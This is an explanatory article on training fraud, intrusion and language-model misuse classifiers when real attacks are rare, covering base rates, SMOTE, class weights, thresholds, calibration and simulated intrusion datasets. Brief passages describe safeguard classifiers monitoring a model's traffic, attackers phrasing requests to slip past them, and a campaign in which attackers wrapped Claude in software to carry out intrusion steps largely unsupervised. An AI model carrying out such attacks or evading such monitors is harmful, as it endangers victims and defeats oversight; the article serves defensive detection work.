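# Training harm classifiers on synthetic examples when real attacks are rare

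## Why real attacks are scarce and what that does to a classifier

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of traffic, such as a card payment, a network connection or a message to a chatbot, is to be part of an attack or of misuse. Banks, network operators and AI companies use these models because they handle far more traffic than their staff could read. Training one normally requires labelled examples of harmless traffic and of real attacks, meaning events that an actual adversary produced. Harmless traffic is easy to collect, but real attacks are scarce, so builders add synthetic examples, which they generate instead of observing. Fraud and intrusion detection have worked this way for decades, and AI companies now do the same for misuse of language models. It is hard to know whether the synthetic attacks resemble the ones that adversaries will later carry out.

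### Three settings

In card fraud, the classifier scores each payment. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) lists the usual inputs: the amount and time, the type of merchant, cardholder details, and how the customer proved their identity. The score rarely decides the outcome alone. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how an online business combines it with rules that fraud investigators write. The system then lets the purchase through, asks for more verification, blocks it, or passes the case to an investigator.

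In network intrusion detection, the classifier scores connections or flows of data. Chou and Jiang (2020), in *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, distinguish signature-based detectors, which match traffic against patterns from known attacks, from anomaly-based detectors, which flag departures from a network's normal behaviour. Anomaly-based detectors therefore have a better chance of catching a new attack. A classifier trained on labelled attacks is more like a signature-based detector than it may seem, because it also depends on attacks its builder has already seen.

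For language models, the classifier reads prompts, responses or whole conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that monitor Claude Fable 5's traffic. When one of them flags a request, the request goes to a model with less biological capability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 the company narrowed it, which cut the number of requests sent to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because some medical research involves the same pathogens and toxins that a weapon-maker wants, and a careful attacker phrases a request as ordinary research.

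### Why labelled attacks are few

Attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, known as the base rate. Lucas and Jurgovsky surveyed fraud research and could find only one public set of real card payments, *creditcard*, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released. It holds 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Fraudulent payments account for 492 of them, or 0.172%.

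Even that rate is high for the market as a whole. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud made up 0.014% to 0.016% of card transactions by number in 2024. A builder who tuned a model to the public dataset and then ran it on ordinary European card traffic would encounter fraud about one-eleventh as often as in the dataset.

Comparable rates for misuse of chatbots are hard to find. The nearest published figures concern users in distress, who are not attackers, but counting them poses the same measurement problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. The company warned that at such rates, small differences in how it measures can change the reported numbers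 significantly.

An attack also gets labeled only if somebody notices it. In the card data that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, investigators assigned each fraud label after consulting the cardholder. Tax and colleagues point out that such labels arrive late or never, and that once a suspicious payment is blocked, no complaint follows, so nobody learns whether it was fraud. When someone misuses a language model, there is usually no equivalent of the cardholder. A person who gets useful help with malware does not report it, and the eventual victim rarely knows which model, if any, was involved.

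Organisations that hold labelled attacks often cannot share them. Payment records are private, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced nearly all the original columns of their dataset with 28 numerical mixtures of them, leaving only time and amount readable. A researcher can train a model on such data but cannot tell what any given fraud consisted of, so the data gives little help in inventing new examples. Network research has relied mostly on artificial traffic. In Chou and Jiang's survey, 46 papers evaluated their methods on a synthetic dataset from 1999, and only four used any of the three listed datasets from real networks. The limit is stricter for child sexual abuse material, because possessing it is a crime in most countries.

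*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox in which better safety training makes a language model produce fewer harmful outputs, leaving less material for training the classifiers that should detect them. The study covered toxic, sycophantic and false answers, not attacks. Developers whose model refuses to discuss weapons presumably have even fewer examples to train on.

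### How much misuse AI companies detect

Company enforcement figures are large and growing fast, but they are not counts of attacks. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). It also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported regions, and the eightfold jump in the first half of 2026 could reflect more users or stricter enforcement as easily as more abuse. The ban labels also contain errors, since Anthropic upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026.

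Child-safety reports are a narrower measure. Anthropic sent 15,079 of them to the US clearing house for such reports in the same six months, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597. OpenAI has noted that several reports can concern the same user or the same file. Most of the cases Anthropic detected involved material that had already been catalogued. It found 12,614 by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and 2,018 with a classifier for uncatalogued material.

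A company can ban millions of accounts and still have only several hundred cases that show how an attack was put together. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and publicly reported since February 2024.

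### Measuring errors when attacks are rare

Running a classifier on traffic whose true labels are known gives four counts: attacks flagged (true positives, TP), attacks missed (false negatives, FN), harmless items flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless items passed (true negatives, TN). The common error measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is 1 minus recall.
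- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, TP / (TP + FP).

All of these measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. Lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate, and at the extreme the classifier flags everything, which gives it perfect recall but makes it useless.

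Calibration is a separate property that requires a classifier's scores to match observed frequencies, so that half of the payments with a score of 0.5 are fraudulent. Tax and colleagues note that calibration is hard to maintain when the fraud rate changes quickly. If a model calibrated on the 2013 card data is applied at the 2024 European base rate, and nothing else changes, Bayes' theorem implies that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 8%.

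The base rate has an even stronger effect on precision. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

If 100 of a service's 10 million conversations are attacks, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, so about 0.9% of its roughly 10,090 alarms are real attacks. With recall held at 90%, the share of real attacks among alarms varies with the false positive rate as follows.

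| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |

Better recall hardly raises the share of alarms that are real attacks. If the classifier caught all 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, that share would rise only to 1%.

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarm at that rate. Axelsson acknowledged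 that the intrusion numbers were assumptions, but the false alarm rate limits what a detector can do as long as attacks are very rare.

Axelsson also calculated how likely an item that raises no alarm is to be harmless. Almost all such items are harmless, however bad the detector is, because almost everything is harmless. In the example above, a classifier that never fired would classify 99.999% of conversations correctly, so the absence of alarms is no evidence that a classifier works.

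Some popular measures don't show the effect of the base rate. Lucas and Jurgovsky explain that a ROC curve looks the same whatever the base rate, because it plots recall against the false positive rate, and each is a ratio within a single class. A plot of precision against recall does change with the base rate. They also discuss scoring fraud models only on the highest-ranked alerts, because investigators can look at a limited number. False alarms do a different kind of harm in automatic systems, where each one can block a genuine customer or close an innocent person's account.

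### Imbalance and missing families

Builders who complain of too few attacks may have either of two problems, and the remedies differ.

One problem is imbalance, where the attacks are few compared with harmless traffic but representative of what attackers do. This alone can spoil training, because a classifier trained to minimise overall error can miss every rare case and still score well. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from mammography, in which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, but always predicting the common class would have been 97.68% accurate. On the public card data, labelling every payment genuine is 99.83% accurate. Rebalancing corrects for this by giving the rare examples more weight, copying them, or adding variants of them.

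The other problem is that the training data may lack whole attack families. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method, so a classifier that learns some of them tends to catch the rest. In most card fraud, according to the EBA and ECB, the thief issues the payment order, often with stolen card details. In credit transfers, more than half of the fraud by value comes from manipulating the payer into sending the money. A classifier trained only on payments ordered by thieves has no examples of payments ordered by manipulated victims. Rebalancing cannot supply them, because it only changes the weight of examples already in the data.

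The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show both problems, imbalance and a lack of any examples. Malware development appears in 560 accounts. Lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one compromised machine to others on the network, appears in only 54, although it was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. Still, a classifier can learn something from 54 examples. A cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved something with no earlier examples. The campaign used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk accounts. The new element was software the attackers had built around Claude, which let it carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft in sequence, largely without human direction. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, had no entry for this, and reweighting earlier cases would not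 have produced an example of it.

Such data also covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught. For instance, it contains few attacks on cloud infrastructure, which may be because attackers seldom ask Claude for help with them or because they ask in ways that escape detection. The counts would look the same in either case.

Coverage is the share of real attacks that belong to families the training data represents well enough for the classifier to catch them. Suppose that of the 100 attacks in the earlier example, 60 belong to such families and the classifier catches 54 of them. The other 40 belong to families absent from the training data, and it catches 2 by luck. Coverage is 60% and true recall is 56%. But if the builder's test set comes from the same source as the training set, it contains only the represented families, and measured recall is 90%. The builder's tests then do not reveal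 that the classifier misses nearly all attacks from the absent families. Reviewing the alarms is unlikely to reveal this either, because reviewers would find 56 real attacks among some 10,000 alarms and have no way of knowing that there were 44 more. Since coverage depends on attacks that nobody noticed, a builder can estimate it but cannot measure it directly.

Builders have four main sources of synthetic examples.

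- Interpolation places new points between real attacks that resemble each other, as the oversampling method SMOTE has done since 2002.
- Simulation runs attacks in a test environment and records the traffic.
- Perturbation against a detector alters an attack until an existing classifier stops flagging it.
- Language-model writing has a model compose harmful requests or conversations, often from a written policy.

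Interpolation creates examples between attacks the builder already has, so it can do little to cover a missing family of attacks. The other three methods can cover one, but only if a person or a model thinks of the attack before the builder has seen it.

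## Oversampling the few real attacks: SMOTE, class weights and thresholds

A builder who has some real attacks and far more harmless traffic can balance the training set by copying each attack many times. In *SMOTE* (2011, a reissue of their 2002 paper), Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues trained a decision tree, which splits the data on one feature at a time, on mammography data with 260 positive examples out of 11,183. When they copied the positives, the tree learned a small region around each one and recognised little beyond it. They instead added new examples between the real ones, so that the tree would learn larger regions. Intharah and colleagues count more than 34,000 works that cite the method. In a random sample of 289 applications, they found 27 in finance and 22 in security.

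### How SMOTE makes a new attack

SMOTE works on examples that consist of numbers, such as the amount of a payment or the size of a network connection. It repeats five steps.

1. Take one real attack, the seed.
2. Find the five real attacks nearest to it.
3. Pick one of those five neighbours at random.
4. Draw a number λ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
5. Add a new attack to the training set at this point:

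new point = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed)

The new point lies on the straight line between the seed and the neighbour, at the seed if λ is 0 and at the neighbour if λ is 1. The builder chooses how many points to add, often adding enough to make the two classes equal in size. No step uses the harmless traffic.

Suppose a bank describes each payment by its amount and the number of days since the card's previous payment. One known fraud is a purchase of €800 on a card that had been idle for 50 days. A neighbouring fraud is a purchase of €900 after 70 days. The difference between them is €100 and 20 days, so with λ = 0.25 the new point is a purchase of €825 after 55 days. This is a believable fraud because, like the two real ones, it is a large purchase on a dormant card.

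Which attacks count as nearest depends on the features' units, since a gap of €100 outweighs a gap of 20 days unless the builder rescales the features first. Chawla and colleagues describe placing synthetic points on the line between two real attacks, but their pseudo-code draws a separate λ for each feature, which would scatter the points over a box with the two attacks at opposite corners. Later work generally uses a single λ, which keeps the points on the line.

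### Neighbours from different families

SMOTE goes wrong when the seed and its neighbour belong to different attack families. Thieves with a list of stolen card numbers often test them with tiny payments in quick succession. Suppose the seed is one such payment, of €1 made 0 days after the previous one, and its neighbour is a dormant-card fraud of €901 made after 60 days. With λ = 0.05, the new point is a €46 payment made after three days, which looks like a supermarket purchase. Any λ between 0.01 and 0.22 gives a payment of €10 to €199 within two weeks of the previous one, so about a fifth of the points on this line look like ordinary shopping, but SMOTE labels them all as fraud.

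SMOTE is most likely to mix attack families when a family is small, and small families are the ones a builder would most like to strengthen. If the builder knows of only three attacks in a family, each has at most two neighbours from that family. At least three of the five neighbours SMOTE uses then come from other families, so on average at least three in five of the synthetic points lie on a line to another family. An attack that is the only known member of its family has no neighbours from its own family, so all of its synthetic points lie on such lines.

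Chawla and colleagues had a version of this problem with a dataset from a simulation of a crushed can. Interpolation could put "interesting" points under the surface, where nothing of interest happens, so they used less SMOTE on that dataset.

To check for misplaced synthetic attacks without training a classifier, a builder can set aside part of the harmless traffic, run SMOTE, and count the synthetic attacks whose nearest original example is one of the harmless items set aside. Intharah and colleagues report that one research group ran this check and found that synthetic points were frequently closer to the majority examples set aside than to the rare class. Harmless traffic is so plentiful that real attacks may also be close to it, so the count needs a baseline, such as the same count on real attacks that SMOTE did not use. Of the 71 empirical studies in the survey, only 6 examined the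 resampled data directly.

### Why a missing family gains nothing

Because λ lies between 0 and 1, every feature of a new point lies between the values of two known attacks. If the largest known fraud is €2,000, SMOTE will never produce one of €2,001. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, describe this limit using the convex hull, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the attacks. SMOTE's points stay within the hull but do not fill it, since each point lies between only two attacks. If the attacks cluster at the corners of a triangle, the synthetic ones lie near its edges and leave the middle empty.

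SMOTE therefore adds no examples of a family outside the hull, however many points the builder generates, and adds examples of a family inside it only if a line between two other attacks happens to cross that family. At most, it may raise coverage by adding examples to a family with few known members.

Sakho and colleagues also studied how the synthetic points spread within the hull. If the number of neighbours stays at five while the number of known attacks grows, each synthetic attack moves closer to the known attack it was built from, so in the limit SMOTE produces near-copies. The typical distance shrinks like (*K*/*n*)^(1/*d*), where *K* is the number of neighbours, *n* the number of known attacks and *d* the number of features. For the 492 frauds in the public card data, this factor would be about 0.1 with two features, but it is about 0.85 with the 29 features used in their experiments.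 The theorem alone gives little reason to expect near-copies when a builder has a few hundred attacks and dozens of features. In their experiments, though, SMOTE behaved much like plain copying when they fixed the depth of the trees.

They also show that the density of SMOTE's synthetic attacks falls to zero at the edge of the attack distribution, even if real attacks are common there. An attacker who uses a known method with a larger sum or faster requests than before ends up at that edge or beyond it. With five neighbours and many known attacks, the strip with few synthetic attacks is thin. Using more neighbours makes the synthetic attacks more varied but widens the strip.

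SMOTE has many variants. Intharah and colleagues examined 37 methods in the family, including the original, and sorted them by what they change: which attacks serve as seeds, how many points each seed produces, how the method picks the neighbour, where it places the new point, what it filters out afterwards, and at what stage of training it runs. Borderline-SMOTE, for example, uses an attack as a seed only if at least half of its nearest neighbours, but not all, are harmless. Some variants place new points slightly beyond the two real attacks, but every variant still starts from attacks that the builder already has.

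SMOTE's straight lines also create a privacy problem. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack on released SMOTE data that looks for lines of three or more points, then identifies real records as the places where at least three of those lines meet. The attack recovered 85% of the real rare-class records on average, with no false hits, and all of them when the common class was at least 20 times as large as the rare one. Fraud data is far more lopsided than that, so a bank could not avoid its privacy rules by sharing SMOTE's output instead of its real fraud records.

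### Class weights and thresholds

Two cheaper remedies create no data. Class weighting changes the penalty for errors. A classifier learns by reducing a total penalty over all its training examples, and the builder multiplies the penalty on each attack by a weight. The usual weight makes the two classes count equally:

weight = number of harmless examples / number of attacks

The public card data has 284,315 genuine payments and 492 frauds. If each fraud is weighted by the ratio of the two, about 578, an error on one fraud adds as much to the training loss as the same error on 578 genuine payments. Repeating each fraud 578 times would have the same effect on the total loss but nearly double the size of the training set.

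The other remedy is to train on the data as it stands and lower the threshold afterwards. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the right threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Write *p* for the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Letting the payment through costs *p* × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

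*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed fraud costs €200 and a false alarm costs €2, the threshold should be 2/202, or about 1%. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors cost the same, which is rarely true of attacks. A classifier that catches almost nothing at 0.5 may therefore rank attacks well and only need a lower threshold.

### Correcting a score to the true base rate

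Balancing the classes also changes what the scores mean. A model that trains on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items learns that half of all traffic is an attack, and its scores are far too high for real traffic. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard correction. Let *p* be the score, *b* the true base rate and *t* the share of attacks in the training data. Then

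corrected score = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*), where *r* = *b*/*t* and *s* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *t*).

If a model trained on balanced data (*t* = 0.5) gives a score of 0.9 on traffic with a base rate of 0.1% (*b* = 0.001), then *r* is 0.002 and *s* is 1.998. The corrected score is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.1998), or about 0.9%, so more than 99 in 100 alarms with this score are false.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. Raising attacks from one in a thousand to one in two multiplies the odds of an attack by 999, so the correction divides the predicted odds by 999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

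| Score after balanced training | True probability at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

As the top row shows, much of the effect of rebalancing comes from moving the threshold. A builder who balances the data and keeps the threshold at 0.5 in effect flags everything with a true probability above the base rate of 0.1%, a threshold nobody chose. By the cost rule above, this is sensible only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

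The correction is exact only if rebalancing changed just the proportion of attacks and the model's scores were accurate for its training data. Copying attacks or discarding harmless items at random meets the first condition, but SMOTE does not because the points it generates differ from the real attacks.

### Who gains from oversampling

The most favourable evidence comes from *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques* (Kovács, 2019), which tested 85 oversamplers on 104 imbalanced datasets. It used four learners: a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine (which separates the classes by the widest possible margin), a decision tree and a small neural network. One measure was the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. According to Intharah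 and colleagues, SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. On average, SMOTE did better than no oversampling for every learner and every measure.

The choice among variants mattered much less. In *Ranking*, the table that accompanies Kovács's smote-variants software, the ten best methods have ROC-AUCs between 0.901 and 0.904. For each learner, the best variant exceeded plain SMOTE by 0.003 to 0.009.

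Kovács did not include class weights, a tuned threshold or the strongest learners for tabular data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, added the tuned threshold and the stronger learners. They started with the same 104 datasets and 24 others, and kept 73 after dropping those that caused technical problems or on which a strong learner was already almost perfect. Besides weaker learners, they tested XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, which build long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They chose settings on one part of the data, measured results on another, and repeated each experiment seven times.

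SMOTE again helped the weak learners, raising the ROC-AUC of the neural network from 0.673 to 0.804 and that of the decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808. XGBoost rose from 0.876 to 0.880, which was within the noise, and CatBoost fell from 0.889 to 0.887. CatBoost without oversampling had a higher average than any weaker learner with it, so a builder would gain more from changing the learner than from adding synthetic attacks. Elor and Averbuch-Elor introduced LightGBM as a strong learner but grouped it with the weak ones in their results because SMOTE raised its score from 0.868 to 0.879. This makes the distinction between weak and strong learners less clear than their conclusion implies.

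Elor and Averbuch-Elor say Kovács found larger gains because Kovács chose each oversampler's settings using results on the test data. When they did the same, all the SMOTE variants appeared to help even the strong learners, but the gains for XGBoost and CatBoost disappeared when they chose settings on separate data. Oversampling adds settings to try, and the more settings a researcher tries on the test data, the more likely one is to look good by luck.

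Their most useful comparison for a working system uses F1, a single score that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. CatBoost scored 0.444 at a threshold of 0.5. SMOTE raised this to 0.529, while moving the threshold on the original model raised it to 0.532. A builder who tested only at 0.5 would credit SMOTE with a large improvement that changing the threshold could have achieved without retraining.

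Chawla and colleagues had compared SMOTE with moving the threshold in 2002, after another researcher suggested that moving the threshold was always worth trying. On their data, SMOTE combined with the removal of some common-class examples did better at every setting. But they made the comparison with a single decision tree on one dataset, in which 29% of the examples belonged to the rare class. Few later studies tested against these simpler methods. Of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, three compared their method with a moved threshold and one with plain class weights.

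Sakho and colleagues trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on the public card data. They scored the forests by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top of the ranking contains many attacks and few false alarms.

| Treatment of the card data | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Copying frauds at random | 0.787 |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 0.786 |
| Class weights | 0.783 |
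| No rebalancing | 0.776 |
| SMOTE | 0.773 |
| Discarding genuine payments at random | 0.751 |

This was one of only two of Sakho and colleagues' 13 original datasets on which rebalancing helped at all, but the gain was about 0.01, and none of it came from SMOTE. They also tried their own variant, which draws points from a bell-shaped distribution around the seed and its neighbours, so that some land outside the convex hull. It scored 0.747 on the card data. Generating points beyond the known attacks does not help if the new points fall where real fraud does not occur.

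All of these experiments split each dataset at random, so the test attacks come from the same families as the training attacks. Even the gains for weak learners show only that a classifier can detect more attacks of the kinds it was trained on.

### Why the measure decides the verdict

In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learners. They scored each of the 636 dataset-learner pairs on several measures, and whether SMOTE did better depended on the measure.

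| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

The G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of harmless items that the classifier lets through. It depends on the threshold and gives the two classes equal weight regardless of their sizes. Balancing the training data makes the classifier flag more items of both classes, so recall rises and the share of harmless items let through falls. The G-mean rises if recall grows by a larger factor than that share shrinks. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of the same width, balanced training produces the threshold with the highest G-mean. When a study reports only the G-mean, readers cannot tell whether the classifier is better or just has a lower threshold.

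The difference is large at a realistic base rate. In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among 10 million conversations, a classifier with a strict threshold might have 50% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It catches 50 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, and its G-mean is 0.71. Lowering the threshold might give 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. The G-mean rises to 0.92 and the classifier catches 40 more attacks, but it raises about 500,000 false alarms, and precision falls from about 5% to 0.02%.

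ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold changes neither. PR-AUC is more informative than ROC-AUC when attacks are rare, so SMOTE's poor showing on it matters more here than its success on the G-mean. However, the loss in PR-AUC is usually small. With a random forest, the median PR-AUC was 0.006 higher without resampling, and with gradient boosting (the method behind XGBoost and CatBoost) the median difference was zero.

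The benchmark by Intharah and colleagues also tests two simpler remedies, class weights and tuned thresholds. With both of these strong learners, class weights performed about as well as SMOTE. A tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the G-mean by about 0.04, though this comparison favours the threshold, because the researchers tuned it to maximise the G-mean. The result shows that SMOTE is unnecessary for raising the G-mean, but not that either method suits a particular system, where missed attacks and false alarms may not be equally serious.

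SMOTE did even worse with TabPFN, a newer model pretrained on millions of artificial tables so that it can classify a new table without further training. Intharah and colleagues ran TabPFN 3.5 on 38 tasks and found that SMOTE lowered its PR-AUC by a median of 0.032 and its ROC-AUC by 0.017. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked examples better than the random forest and gradient boosting did. Builders have less reason to oversample as learners improve.

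The results were also poor for data with many features. On five datasets with at least 100 features, SMOTE raised the G-mean in 24 of 30 comparisons but raised PR-AUC in only 9. Network and payment systems can easily have that many features, whereas half of the dataset entries in the survey that state a size have nine or fewer.

### Damage to probabilities

The survey's benchmark measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. SMOTE worsened calibration in 470 of the 636 pairs. In medical prediction and related fields, where doctors may act on the probability itself, Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that calibration was worse with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

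Liu used expected calibration error to measure the damage for random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets, with ten repetitions. This error is the average gap between the predicted and observed share of positives across ten bands of predictions.

| Treatment | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Copying rare examples | 0.064 |
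| Discarding common examples | 0.186 |

Liu's conclusion that SMOTE does real but small harm is too reassuring for rare attacks. In four of the five datasets, at least 23% of the examples belonged to the rare class. In the fifth, only 1.4% did, and SMOTE raised the average error in the predicted probability from 0.008 to 0.019, which is larger than the base rate. Card fraud is roughly ten to a hundred times rarer still, and Liu notes that the findings may not hold for such data.

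Discarding common examples did the most harm, with an error of 0.395 on the same dataset. Liu blames the small training set of about 50 examples, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same error. But discarding also produces a balanced random sample, so this control cannot separate the effects of a small sample and a false base rate. A small sample with the original 1.4% of positives would have separated them.

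Liu also tested the base-rate correction after SMOTE with gradient boosting, and the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what attacks look like as well as how many there are, so a formula that adjusts only the base rate cannot undo it. The argument is sound in principle, but the experiment is weak support for it. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 without resampling, so even a perfect correction for SMOTE could hardly have improved on 0.090.

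Recalibration on held-out data worked much better. The builder sets aside real examples at their natural base rate, compares the model's scores with the outcomes, and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Platt scaling cut the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. But ROC-AUC fell from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848 after Platt scaling, slightly below the untreated model's 0.850. Liu did not recalibrate the untreated model, which might have done as well without any synthetic data. Recalibration also uses up real attacks that the builder could otherwise have trained on.

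How much calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Investigators who review the 200 highest-ranked payments each day need only a correct ranking. A system that compares the expected loss with the cost of blocking a customer, or combines scores from several models, needs calibrated probabilities.

### When oversampling is still reasonable

The sensible baseline is the strongest available learner trained on the original data, with a tuned threshold and perhaps class weights. Oversampling is worth adding only if it improves on this baseline. The comparison should use PR-AUC, or recall at an acceptable false positive rate, measured on real traffic at its natural base rate. The builder should resample only the training data.

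Oversampling can still be worthwhile when the threshold can't be changed, as in some older systems that return only a yes or no using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing helped every learner they tested under this condition. For strong learners, duplicating randomly chosen attacks worked as well as SMOTE, so they recommend duplication.

A builder may also have to use a weak learner, for instance because a device has little memory or must decide within microseconds. The small neural network in their tests had an F1 of 0.188 at the default threshold. Moving the threshold, which takes less compute than SMOTE, raised it to 0.303. SMOTE did clearly better, raising it to 0.411, though CatBoost with a tuned threshold reached 0.532.

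When only dozens of attacks are known, oversampling is worth trying, but its effect is hard to predict. Sakho and colleagues removed rare examples from a speech dataset until about 39 remained, making up 1% of the data. SMOTE raised PR-AUC from 0.198 to 0.224, and their bell-shaped variant raised it to 0.269. On a California dataset cut down in the same way, to about 100 rare examples, SMOTE lowered PR-AUC from 0.298 to 0.242, while the variant raised it to 0.322.

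If investigators have sorted the attacks into families, a builder can run SMOTE separately within each family that has at least six known members. This prevents the supermarket payments in the earlier example, because every seed has five neighbours of its own kind. The closest test of this idea is Cluster-SMOTE, which interpolates within groups that an algorithm finds in the rare class. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, its ROC-AUC and PR-AUC were no better than plain SMOTE's with strong learners. Families that people have identified might work better than automatic groups, but a family with only one or two known attacks would still need examples from elsewhere.

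## Simulating attacks in a test network: the record of intrusion detection

Developers who have no examples of a type of attack to train a classifier on can carry out the attack on a private test network and record the traffic. Intrusion detection researchers have trained and tested classifiers on such recordings since the late 1990s. The recordings are synthetic examples because researchers run the attacks from a list, although the packets are real. Classifiers trained on them usually score very well on the same test network and badly on any other.

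### How researchers build the datasets

Most public intrusion datasets come from roughly the same procedure.

1. Researchers connect a few dozen machines that stand in for an organisation's computers and for the outside world.
2. Scripts on some machines imitate ordinary users.
3. Other machines launch attacks with known tools on a fixed schedule.
4. A program groups the packets into flows, each covering one exchange between two machines, and computes features such as duration and number of bytes.
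5. A script labels the flows, often by checking whether they came from the attacker's address during a scheduled attack.

The test networks are small. Chou and Jiang list 21 network addresses for CIC-IDS2017 and 45 for UNSW-NB15, two widely used datasets. Servers running a commercial traffic generator produced both the harmless and the malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15 (Magán-Carrión, Urda and colleagues, 2021, *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration*).

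### From KDD Cup 1999 to CIC-IDS2017

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation* describes the first standard datasets of this kind, which the laboratory produced in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test network imitated a small US Air Force base. The 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a version of the 1998 recordings, and the resulting table of 4.9 million records became the field's most popular benchmark.

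In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their data. KDnuggets (2007) went further, saying that the traffic's data rates were far below those of a medium-sized network and that nobody had ever shown the traffic looked like a real network's.

*An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the 1999 recordings with real traffic from a university server. It found traces of the simulation that could let a detector catch new attacks with artificially few false alarms. One was in the time to live (TTL), a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. According to KDnuggets, all the malicious packets had a TTL of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254, so a detector could catch the staged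 attacks using only the TTL, which has nothing to do with whether a packet is part of an attack.

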